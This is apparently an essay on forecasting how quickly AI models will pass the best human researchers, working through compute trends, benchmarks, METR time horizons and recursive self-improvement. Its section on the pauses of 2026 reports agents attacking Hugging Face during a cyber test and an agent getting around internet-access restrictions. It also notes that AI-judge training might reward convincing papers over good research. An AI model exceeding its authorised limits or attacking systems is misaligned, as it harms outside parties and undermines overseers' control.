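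Greenblatt was estimating how much further models would improve after matching the top people, so using his figure for the crossing itself applies it beyond its original purpose. He also assumed that each order of magnitude would make models cheaper and somewhat faster as well as more skilled.

### Where does 1.2 SDs per OOM come from?

Greenblatt started with exams that both people and models have taken, and converted the percentiles of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into SDs. GPT-4 was ahead by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT, 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE and 1.9 on AP calculus, an average of 1.2. He thinks GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5, or 1 to 1.5 OOMs more, so the average gain was 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM.

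The values from individual exams range from 0.3 to 1.9. Some of this spread comes from score ceilings, because GPT-4 scored close to the maximum on the verbal GRE and could not have shown a much larger gain. The compute gap is also an estimate, based partly on OpenAI charging about 20 times as much per token for GPT-4 as for GPT-3.5.

These SDs also describe everyone who sits an exam, while the 5-SD range describes one profession, so the units don't match. If scientists' scores varied only half as much as those of all exam-takers, a gain of one SD on the exam would equal two SDs among scientists, and the crossing would take half as long. Greenblatt calls his approach messy for this reason, but he thinks his other errors are bigger.

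His second source is OpenAI's reasoning models. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, and on AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, o1 was about one SD better than o1-preview, and o3 was about one SD better than o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. Greenblatt guesses that o1 also used about ten times as much as o1-preview, which gives 1 SD per OOM.

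But he counts only reinforcement learning compute. Total training compute probably grew less than tenfold at each step, in which case each OOM of the total was worth more than one SD. Contest problems are easy to mark, which favours reinforcement learning and biases the estimate in the other direction.

Data on human brains give a much higher estimate. An SD of brain size is about 12% of volume, so a brain ten times as big would be about 20 SDs larger. Each SD of size goes with about 0.3 SDs of IQ, so the estimate is 6 SDs of IQ per OOM. This assumes that a tenfold increase in brain size is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. If ten times the compute is instead split between a network only about three times as big and more training data, the estimate falls to 3 SDs. Greenblatt's overall range from this source is 2 to 6 SDs per OOM.

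Like Grace's estimate for chess players, this one is weak because bigger brains may work better for reasons other than their size. It also extrapolates from differences in size of 10% or 20% to a tenfold difference that no human has ever had.

The last source is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human player to somewhat above the best. Reading the numbers off a chart by eye, Greenblatt estimates that it gained 1.9 SDs for a little under three times the compute, or roughly 4 SDs per OOM. The final version used a bigger network and seems to have needed more compute to reach the same levels, so he widens the estimate to between 2 and 4 SDs per OOM. He adds that it might be closer to 1 if the program could not search through possible moves during a game.

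None of these four sources measures research ability. The two that use language models both give about 1. Greenblatt says the brain comparison raised his best guess somewhat, partly because he expects AI to gain more from each OOM once it is far beyond people. For models still within the human range, 1 has slightly better support than 1.2.

### What happens if the inputs change?

With 15-fold growth a year and a range of 5 SDs, the crossing times are:

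| SDs per OOM | Source of the figure | SDs gained a year | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasoning models on contests | 1.2 | 4.3 years |
| 1.2 | Greenblatt's best guess | 1.4 | 3.5 years |
| 2 | Bottom of the brain-size and AlphaGo Zero ranges | 2.4 | 2.1 years |
| 4 | Top of the AlphaGo Zero range | 4.7 | 1.1 years |
| 6 | Top of the brain-size range | 7.1 | 0.7 years |

The growth rate matters less, because estimates of it differ less. Aschenbrenner's trend of roughly tenfold growth a year, or one order of magnitude, would lengthen the central estimate from 3.5 years to 4.2.

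The estimate depends a good deal on which people define the range. If the range starts at a limited researcher two SDs below the median, which is closer to the original argument, it spans 7 SDs and takes 5 years to cross. The range is much narrower if it includes only people at leading AI companies. Greenblatt suggests that the median employee at such a company might be 1.5 SDs above the median of the wider field, and the best few 4.5 SDs above it. Models would cover the 3 SDs between them in about two years.

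Combining the most extreme inputs gives estimates of five months (3 standard deviations at 6 per order of magnitude) and seven years (7 standard deviations at 1 per order of magnitude, with tenfold annual growth). Even seven years is far shorter than the 49 years chess programs took. The formula cannot explain that difference because its inputs come from different kinds of AI.

### Counting ranks instead of SDs

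Greenblatt also describes a model based on rank, in which each tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI's rank in a profession 20-fold, for example from 2,000th to 100th. If effective compute grows by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, rank improves by 20^1.18, or about 34-fold a year. He thinks the rule holds only within roughly the top quarter of a profession, so the natural starting point among 2 million people is rank 500,000. Reaching first place from there would take ln(500,000) ÷ ln(34), or about 3.7 years.

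The SD model covers the same stretch in about three years, because rank 500,000 is already 0.7 SDs above the median. The two also take different routes:

| Years of steady progress | Rank in the SD model | Rank in the rank-order model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 | 37,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 470 | 430 |
| 3 | 1 | 13 |
| 3.7 | Beyond the best person | 1 |

The SD model moves through the last few hundred people much faster than the rank model because a normal distribution has so few people at its far end. Greenblatt prefers SDs overall, but he suspects ranks are more accurate around the very best people, since AI has passed through that stretch more slowly than the SD model implies. He thinks the rank model is too slow above the human range. For example, he thinks the best Go program that developers could build today would beat the best player from a billion Earths.

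The two answers are only eight months apart, but they don't independently confirm each other, because both models are based on the same guess about what an OOM is worth. If that guess is wrong, both answers are wrong.

### Does the formula fit the past?

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Over those three and a half years, the formula predicts a gain of about 4.9 SDs, nearly the whole distance from the median to the best of 2 million people. Checking this prediction requires human percentiles for both models, and very few tests have them.

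Two tests let us check the formula over shorter periods. On the detective cases in Leelawat and Griffin's study, models went from the 15th percentile of students with GPT-4o to the 98th with GPT-5, a gain of about 3.1 SDs in 15 months. The formula predicts 1.8, but the SD comes from only five students and could easily be wrong by a third or more. On the virology troubleshooting test, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat about 61% of expert virologists in February 2024 and o3 beat 94% in April 2025, a gain of 1.3 SDs in 14 months, close to the 1.6 the formula predicts.

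GPQA scores are loosely consistent with the formula, which predicts a gain of 2.1 SDs between GPT-4 and o1-preview. If o1-preview was about level with the average expert, GPT-4 should have been about two SDs below. It was roughly 30 percentage points below, so the prediction holds if experts' scores have an SD of about 15 points. That is plausible, but nobody has published the figure. Later scores cannot test the formula, because a model that gets 96% of the questions right has no room to show another two or three SDs of improvement.

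In mathematics, models have improved at least as fast as predicted. Suppose GPT-4 was two SDs below the median mathematician, which seems generous for a model that often made mistakes in school algebra. Adding 4.9 SDs puts the best models of September 2026 at 2.9 SDs above the median, or about 3,700th out of 2 million. By then, models had settled questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. They succeeded partly because they made many attempts, but a mathematician ranked 3,700th would probably not have settled these questions even with many more attempts.

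Results on open-ended research fit poorly with steady progress. If GPT-4 had started one SD below the median researcher, steady progress would now place the best agents about 100th in the world. But specialists rejected the agents' papers in the shadow evaluations, and none of the 135 papers in the larger follow-up test met all of that test's conditions. Models also seem weak at abilities that research depends on. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that results on a new benchmark based on a complex board game suggest AI struggles to learn from experience. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's latest tests, its own researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

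The formula could still hold if GPT-4 started much lower. If the best agents are now level with the median researcher, the formula implies that GPT-4 was 4.9 SDs below the median, worse than practically everyone in the profession. This isn't absurd, since GPT-4 could not run a research project at all. But this starting point was chosen to make the formula fit, so the fit is not evidence for the formula. Under the formula, agents at the median in September 2026 would pass the best researchers in spring 2030, and agents two SDs below the median that month would do so in the second half of 2031.

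Some evidence suggests that agents are improving quickly at real research tasks, though their level is still low. In its November update on its own researchers' work, OpenAI reports that agents' success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, so agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on tasks half as long. Success in October still varied widely by type of work, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Part of the rise may also come from the choice of tasks, as OpenAI warns that staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

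### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Forecasters who distrust estimates of SDs can instead use trends in the models' own results. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The average rise between the first and last models in that series, o1-mini (136.6) and Claude Fable 5 (162.5, June 2026), is just under 15 points a year. iXBT reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index.

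The line is much less straight if it starts with GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. Almost a year later, the record was only 126.5. Of the 36 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, fewer than four came in the first 15 months. The SD formula predicts a gain of 1.8 SDs over those months, more than a third of the whole distance. GPT-4 may have been unusually far ahead of its rivals, and the 90% interval on its score is about nine points wide. Still, "steady progress" describes the past two years much better than the past three and a half. Companies' own versions of the index don't all show a steady pace either. METR found that Anthropic's has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

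An ECI score does not correspond to a human percentile. According to the website Globaia, Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. A model that scores 160 is half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its score doesn't show whether it is above or below the median scientist.

Dividing 15 ECI points a year by 1.4 SDs a year gives about 11 points per SD. Using that as a conversion rate to check the speed of 1.4 SDs a year would be circular, because the rate already assumes that speed. An independent conversion would need groups of people to take the same benchmarks as the models, so that Epoch AI could place them on the scale. Even then, a shared score would be hard to interpret because models' abilities are uneven across tasks.

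Leading models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in a single year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). No one can convert that gain into standard deviations.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon seems closer to a human scale because it is measured in human working time. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

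How fast the horizon doubles depends on which models go into the trend. METR (2026) published three figures in January. The last column below applies each one to a jump from 12 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from 12 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 3.6-fold | 4.0 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 2.6 years |
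| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.8 years |

The measured doubling time also depends on the mix of tasks. On METR's previous set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89. In March, METR also corrected a modelling mistake that had affected its measurements. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 and about 135 for 2025 up to August. A fair summary is a doubling time of three to seven months.

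The recent measurements are too imprecise to narrow this down. Only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more have measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. Models now solve most of the hardest tasks, so it is hard to put an upper limit on what they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

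In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. After Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours the next month, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast had been much too low, though she did not take the exact figure literally. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of more than three and a half doublings, or between one and two years of progress on METR's trends. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

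METR released a new version of the chart on 20 November in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and some that need judgement. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

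### Why a 12-hour horizon is not a percentile

A model's time horizon doesn't show how many human experts it would beat. METR bases a task's length on the times of the people who completed it, leaving out those who failed. If six of ten engineers finish a task, in eight hours on average, it counts as an eight-hour task. A model that succeeds half the time on such tasks has a horizon of eight hours, whether it would beat most of the ten engineers or only a few. The same model could have a far shorter horizon on other kinds of work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

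Task length is also a strange way to rank scientists. A mediocre researcher and a brilliant one can both spend three years on a project and finish it. They differ mostly in the quality of their results, which a time horizon does not measure.

The doublings also differ in difficulty. Forecasters often take the logarithm of the horizon so that each doubling counts the same, as Epoch AI does when it tests for acceleration. Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

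This affects the fastest trends. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with horizons of a few minutes, were near the start of that easy stretch, and o1 was past it by December 2024, with a horizon of about 40 minutes. Trends that begin in 2023 or 2024 therefore include several easy doublings, so the 89-day figure may overstate how quickly models' underlying ability was growing.

The people in METR's sample are another problem. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they have about five years' experience on average. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin calls the sample small and biased, and many of the tasks unrealistic. METR agrees that the tasks are cleaner than real work. It also says the times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because its contractors lack the background knowledge that someone doing the job would have. A two-hour task in METR's set is closer to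 two hours of work for a new hire than for an expert.

### From benchmarks to real research tasks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam tries to measure how much this matters. He assumes, as a rule of thumb, that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which agrees with the middle of METR's range. He then compares the horizons this implies with data on what agents do inside AI companies. On real research tasks, agents succeed 80% of the time only when the task would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI or 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

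A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if real tasks followed the same trend as the benchmark, agents would reach each level about 20 months later than the chart implies. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. This is a larger problem, because at that slower rate the delay gets longer every month.

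His conclusion depends on the success rate he chose. OpenAI's figures imply that the tasks agents could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in length in the seven months from March to October, which is near the slow end of METR's range. Agents' ability to finish long tasks occasionally may be improving faster than their reliability on short ones. The trend at the lower success rate may be more useful for forecasting scientific discoveries, because someone can discard the failures, but the 80% trend is the better guide to when a company could let agents do its research unsupervised.

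## What could make the crossing faster or slower than the trend?

The estimate of three and a half years assumes that models keep gaining ability at today's rate until they pass the best people. At half that rate the crossing would take seven years, and at three times that rate about 1.2. A gradual change of pace can matter even more:

| Pace of progress | Crossing time |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 3.5 years |
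| Doubles every two years | 2.3 years |
| Doubles every year | 1.8 years |
| Halves every three years | 7.2 years |
| Halves every two years | Never |

In the last row, each two-year period adds half as much as the one before. This limits the total gain to what 2.9 years at today's rate would produce, so models get most of the way across the range and then stall.

### When AI improves AI

Better algorithms let a company train a more capable model on the same chips, and its researchers can then use that model to find the next improvement. But improvements usually get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Progress speeds up by itself only if the help from each new model more than makes up for the added difficulty.

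*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a condition that companies could check. Suppose a company stops adding staff and chips, its algorithms become 10% more efficient, and keeping up the same pace now takes 10% more research effort. If the better model adds 15% to the company's research effort, each improvement arrives sooner than the last. If it adds only 5%, each improvement takes longer and progress fizzles out.

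The general condition multiplies three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%.

**return to research × research effort gained from better AI × AI ability gained from better algorithms > 1**

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes the return to research about 1. For the third term, they use the finding that a model's ECI score rises by about 6.5 points each time its training compute grows 2.7-fold, and assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity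 by more than that.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic staff reported in a company survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. On these figures, a 10% improvement in algorithms adds 5% to 6% to research effort, but the condition requires 10%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

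Both main inputs are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence best guess of about 1.55, which would be less than 3% a point. But one estimate they cite puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point. The fourfold figure would then meet the condition, but 1.55 would still fall far short. The result therefore depends most on how much AI helps researchers.

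A feedback loop in which AI helps improve algorithms can shorten the crossing even if it is too weak to sustain itself. If the loop has half the strength it needs to sustain itself, each gain from new staff and chips leads to a second gain half as large as the original, a third a quarter as large, and so on, for a total of twice the original gain. Algorithms would eventually improve about twice as fast as they would without AI's help, provided the company kept adding staff and chips. Some of this help is already in the measured trend, so adding all of it to the trend would count that part twice.

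### How much of its own development does Claude lead?

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does, based on internal records such as Slack messages. The scale, which Epoch AI developed, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the "leads" level, Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

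The index is not based on an outside standard. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this, along with the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work.

The share of work Claude does is also not a measure of how much faster projects finish. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no other help, the other 74% would take people as long as before, so projects would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. The slowest remaining step limits overall speed, and The Decoder reports that at Anthropic this step is now human code review.

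Anthropic says it has found no sustained twofold acceleration. Progress on its internal ECI sped up 1.9-fold, but extra chips and staff could account for part of that. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also concluded in 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

Other signs suggest that AI's help is growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with its researchers' decisions. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This is one of the few hints that models are improving at research judgement, though it comes from a company judging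 its own product.

### Why an acceleration might stop early

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with the parts of training that are easy to check, which could produce only a short burst of progress. If training a model involves two equally expensive steps and AI makes only one of them cheaper, the total cost can fall by at most half, even if that step becomes free. Some steps also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

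Experiments are another possible bottleneck, because researchers need chips to test ideas. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of its models. A million AI researchers would still have to share those chips. Other forecasters think cleverer experiments could get around the shortage. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* raises the possibility that, once AI does the research, better algorithms alone could take it from human level to superintelligence within a few months or years. Cunningham and colleagues cite an inconclusive attempt to measure how easily extra researchers can replace extra chips.

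The speed of the crossing also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that many economic models make runaway growth look too easy because they neglect this delay. If building each new generation of AI takes four months, a company gets only three generations a year, however good they are. Ability can grow without limit by a fixed date only if the delays shrink towards zero. If they were four months, two months, one month and so on, infinitely many generations would fit into eight months. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date, which could still shorten the crossing considerably.

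An acceleration might also be limited to the skills that AI companies use to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as opposed to the broad ones the rest of the economy needs. If so, models might soon pass the best programmers while still choosing experiments poorly. But progress in narrow capabilities could spread to broad ones. For example, an AI that was only good at optimising algorithms might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which would help in every science.

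None of this rules out a large acceleration. In a July 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote that they did not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in *When AI Builds AI* that an extreme acceleration might be hard to detect or rule out in advance. In a 2025 pilot survey by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) gave 8%.

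### After full automation

Greenblatt, whose estimates produced the three-and-a-half-year figure, expects much faster progress once AI can do AI research without people. In the same post for Redwood Research, he guesses that if a company with such AI went as fast as it could, effective compute would grow by about six orders of magnitude in the first year. That is about five years of progress at the current pace. At 1.2 SDs per order of magnitude, models would gain 7.2 SDs that year and cover the 5 SDs from the median member of a profession to the best in about eight months.

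However, this year of rapid progress would come late. Greenblatt imagines that when automation is complete, the AI is already about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher and, after some time to adapt, about as good as the 100th-best human in similar professions. Models would by then have almost finished crossing the human range in those fields, so the extra speed would help most in sciences where they were still far behind.

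A partial speed-up before full automation could matter more for the crossing than full automation itself. In one of Greenblatt's examples, models reach the level of the median employee at an AI company in 2027 and fully automate its research by the start of 2028. If AI's help tripled the pace of progress over that year, models would make three years' worth of progress in one.

Greenblatt can also easily imagine each order of magnitude becoming worth 4 to 6 SDs around the time AI reaches human level, although he thinks this unlikely. That range would be closer to his estimates from human brain size. Models would then cross 5 SDs in 8 to 13 months if effective compute kept growing at today's rate, or in 7 to 11 weeks if it grew by six orders of magnitude a year. The estimate in weeks relies on high guesses for both the value of each order of magnitude and the growth rate, and nobody has yet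 observed either in a language model.

### Would the last stretch be the quickest?

*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, an online essay, argues that small improvements have the largest effects near the top of the human range. In 1905, while working full-time at a patent office, Albert Einstein explained Brownian motion, introduced special relativity and proposed that light comes in discrete packets. Most physicists rejected the last idea for years. His brain had not needed three times as much training as theirs. If small differences in a brain can matter this much, small changes to an AI at that level might let it make discoveries that were far out of reach a few months earlier.

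The bell curve gives this some support. Among 2 million people whose ability is normally distributed, the best is on average only about 0.2 SDs ahead of the second best. Models gaining 1.4 SDs a year would close that gap in under two months.

Readers of the essay offered a simpler explanation for Einstein's success. Someone slightly ahead of everyone else makes the available discoveries first, so a small lead in ability can produce a huge lead in results. Einstein's success would then be weak evidence of how much ability the discoveries required. Another reader suggested that evolution never selected people for abstract physics, so a lucky variation could make a brain much better at it. Developers already tune AI for abstract reasoning, which may leave fewer easy gains of that kind.

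The essay's argument is also mostly about what a model could achieve once it reached the top of the human range. A model would still have to gain the same 5 SDs to get there from the median, and Greenblatt suspects that progress is slow over the last part. A forecaster could reasonably expect both slow progress in ability near the top and sudden progress in discoveries.

### A different kind of AI

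Steven Byrnes expects the fastest crossing, but not from language models, which he thinks will never reach superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that the core of human intelligence is a fairly simple learning algorithm that researchers have not found yet. His main evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he describes as more or less one learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times. People learned farming and rocketry without evolution redesigning the cortex for either.

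Byrnes thinks that once researchers have an AI of this kind that does anything impressive, they would need 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. He contrasts this with the *AI 2027* scenario, in which the same progress with language models takes millions of person-years of research. He expects reaching superintelligence this way to take at most two calendar years, and perhaps less than a week if one training run is enough. He also guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train such an AI to human level.

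Byrnes reasons that when an AI learns without imitating people, the hard part of its development comes before anyone notices it. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human took very little more. Language models copy human text, which makes it easy for them to reach human level but hard to surpass it.

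Critics ask why nobody has found the algorithm, given how much money it would be worth. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but points out that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. He also challenges anyone who expects slow progress to name a cause for the delay, because he can't see one. His failure to see one is weak evidence about a system that does not exist, since new technologies often run into problems their designers did not foresee.

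The brain shows that much more efficient learning is possible, so forecasts should give some weight to a sudden change of method. Greenblatt estimated about a 10% chance that, before AI fully automates AI research, there will be a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress. But Byrnes guesses that AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, so even a crossing that takes two years or less could be a very long time away.

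### Chips, money and electricity

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 4.5-fold a year, it would grow about 190-fold in another three and a half years. For the steady trend to continue, someone has to build and pay for most of that increase.

The crossing would be much slower if compute stopped growing. If algorithmic efficiency still tripled each year, effective compute would rise by about half an order of magnitude a year, and 5 SDs would take 8.7 years at 1.2 SDs per order of magnitude. If compute also about doubled each year, the crossing would take a little over five years.

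Even these figures could be optimistic, because many algorithmic improvements help mostly in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms are useless until a company has enough compute to exploit them. A freeze on compute would then eventually stop progress.

Limited funding and local politics could both slow data centre construction. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, which helps them buy chips, but their budgets still depend largely on investors' expectations. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion in total.

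Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and compute. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall from energy or chip shortages possible but unlikely, because its measurements show no flattening so far. Those measurements are poor evidence about a future stall, since a power shortage might not affect them until it begins.

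### Work that is hard to check

In March 2025 Thane Ruthenis predicted in *A Bear Case* that reinforcement learning would not carry over well from problems with easily checked answers to other work. He gave enough detail for others to compare his forecast with what happened:

| Prediction | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath would probably fall by the end of 2025 | The hardest level, added in July 2025, fell in September 2026 |
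| Longer reasoning would probably not lead to AI "solving" mathematics | Models settled several famous problems but failed on many others |
| Claims that AI had innovated by itself would prove misleading or cherry-picked | The October 2025 Erdős claim was false, but models made real discoveries from May 2026 |
| Agents would keep failing at long, complex work | They completed 12-hour software tasks about half the time, but still did poorly at whole research projects |
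| Training would not carry over well to work that is hard to check | Models remained weaker at judgement than at coding |

Ruthenis was too pessimistic about mathematics and software. He had written that if AI solved mathematics, his other predictions might be wrong too. Models have not solved all of mathematics, but they have gone much further than he expected. His last prediction has held up best. If skills that are hard to check improve at half the pace of the rest, models would take seven years to cross the human range in them, instead of three and a half.

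AI judges could remove this limit if they graded research well enough to train other models. They already write better reviews than many experts. But they have also graded weak papers too leniently and favored AI writing, so a model trained on their grades might learn to write convincing papers instead of doing good research.

Developers also have few examples of the best human thinking to train on. Published papers mostly leave out the ideas researchers abandoned and why, which a model would need to learn good judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most progress in algorithms has really been progress in data. Filtering bad text from training data probably helps only once, but AI could help design new training tasks, so this shortage may ease.

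Physical experiments are harder to speed up. Suppose a wheat trial needs eight months in the field and four months of planning and analysis. An AI that did the planning and analysis instantly would shorten the project from twelve months to eight. The wait for the crop mainly limits the pace of discovery, and the AI could still reason better than any agronomist. But the wait also slows the AI's learning. A model can attempt thousands of mathematics problems in the time one crop takes to grow, so training on real field trials would give it very little feedback.

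### The pauses of 2026

Companies can also slow down on purpose. OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a July cyber test. In response, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

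In September, an agent in another OpenAI training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The same month, Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

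The two-week pause in August hardly affects the estimate, since it is only about 1% of three and a half years. A single longer pause would add at most its own length. Regular pauses would add up. If training stopped for three months every year, the crossing would take about 4.7 years instead of 3.5.

Shelving a release keeps a model from the public, but the company may still be able to use it for research. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts came from a model it had not released. Someone who tracks only public models could therefore wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

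### Forecasts with different finishing lines

Published forecasts range from 2028 to 2050, partly because they describe different events. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without people would exist by the end of 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's April and May survey of its panel, published in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), defined AGI as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

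| Source | What would have to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (a target) | An AI researcher that sets its own questions and needs less supervision | March 2028 |
| Clark | An AI that could build its own successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | 2030 or sooner |
| Ruthenis | AGI, after a new approach to AI | About 2030 to 2040 |
| Byrnes | AGI of a different kind from language models | About 2030 to 2050 |
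| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 (median) |

Both dates could be right, because OpenAI could meet its target with a system that asks mediocre questions, while the institute's definition is not met if AI falls short in even one occupation. The institute's medians are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel thought about 80% likely. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

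The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead of the forecasting group AI Futures, estimated that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach a year of human work in the second half of 2028. That date is close to Clark's, but it is when models would succeed half the time on tasks like METR's, which are tidier than real research.

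The same arrival date can also follow a slow crossing or a fast one. Patel and Byrnes could both be right about 2030, but Patel expects language models to get there after years of progress, whereas the AI that Byrnes has in mind might have looked useless as late as 2028.
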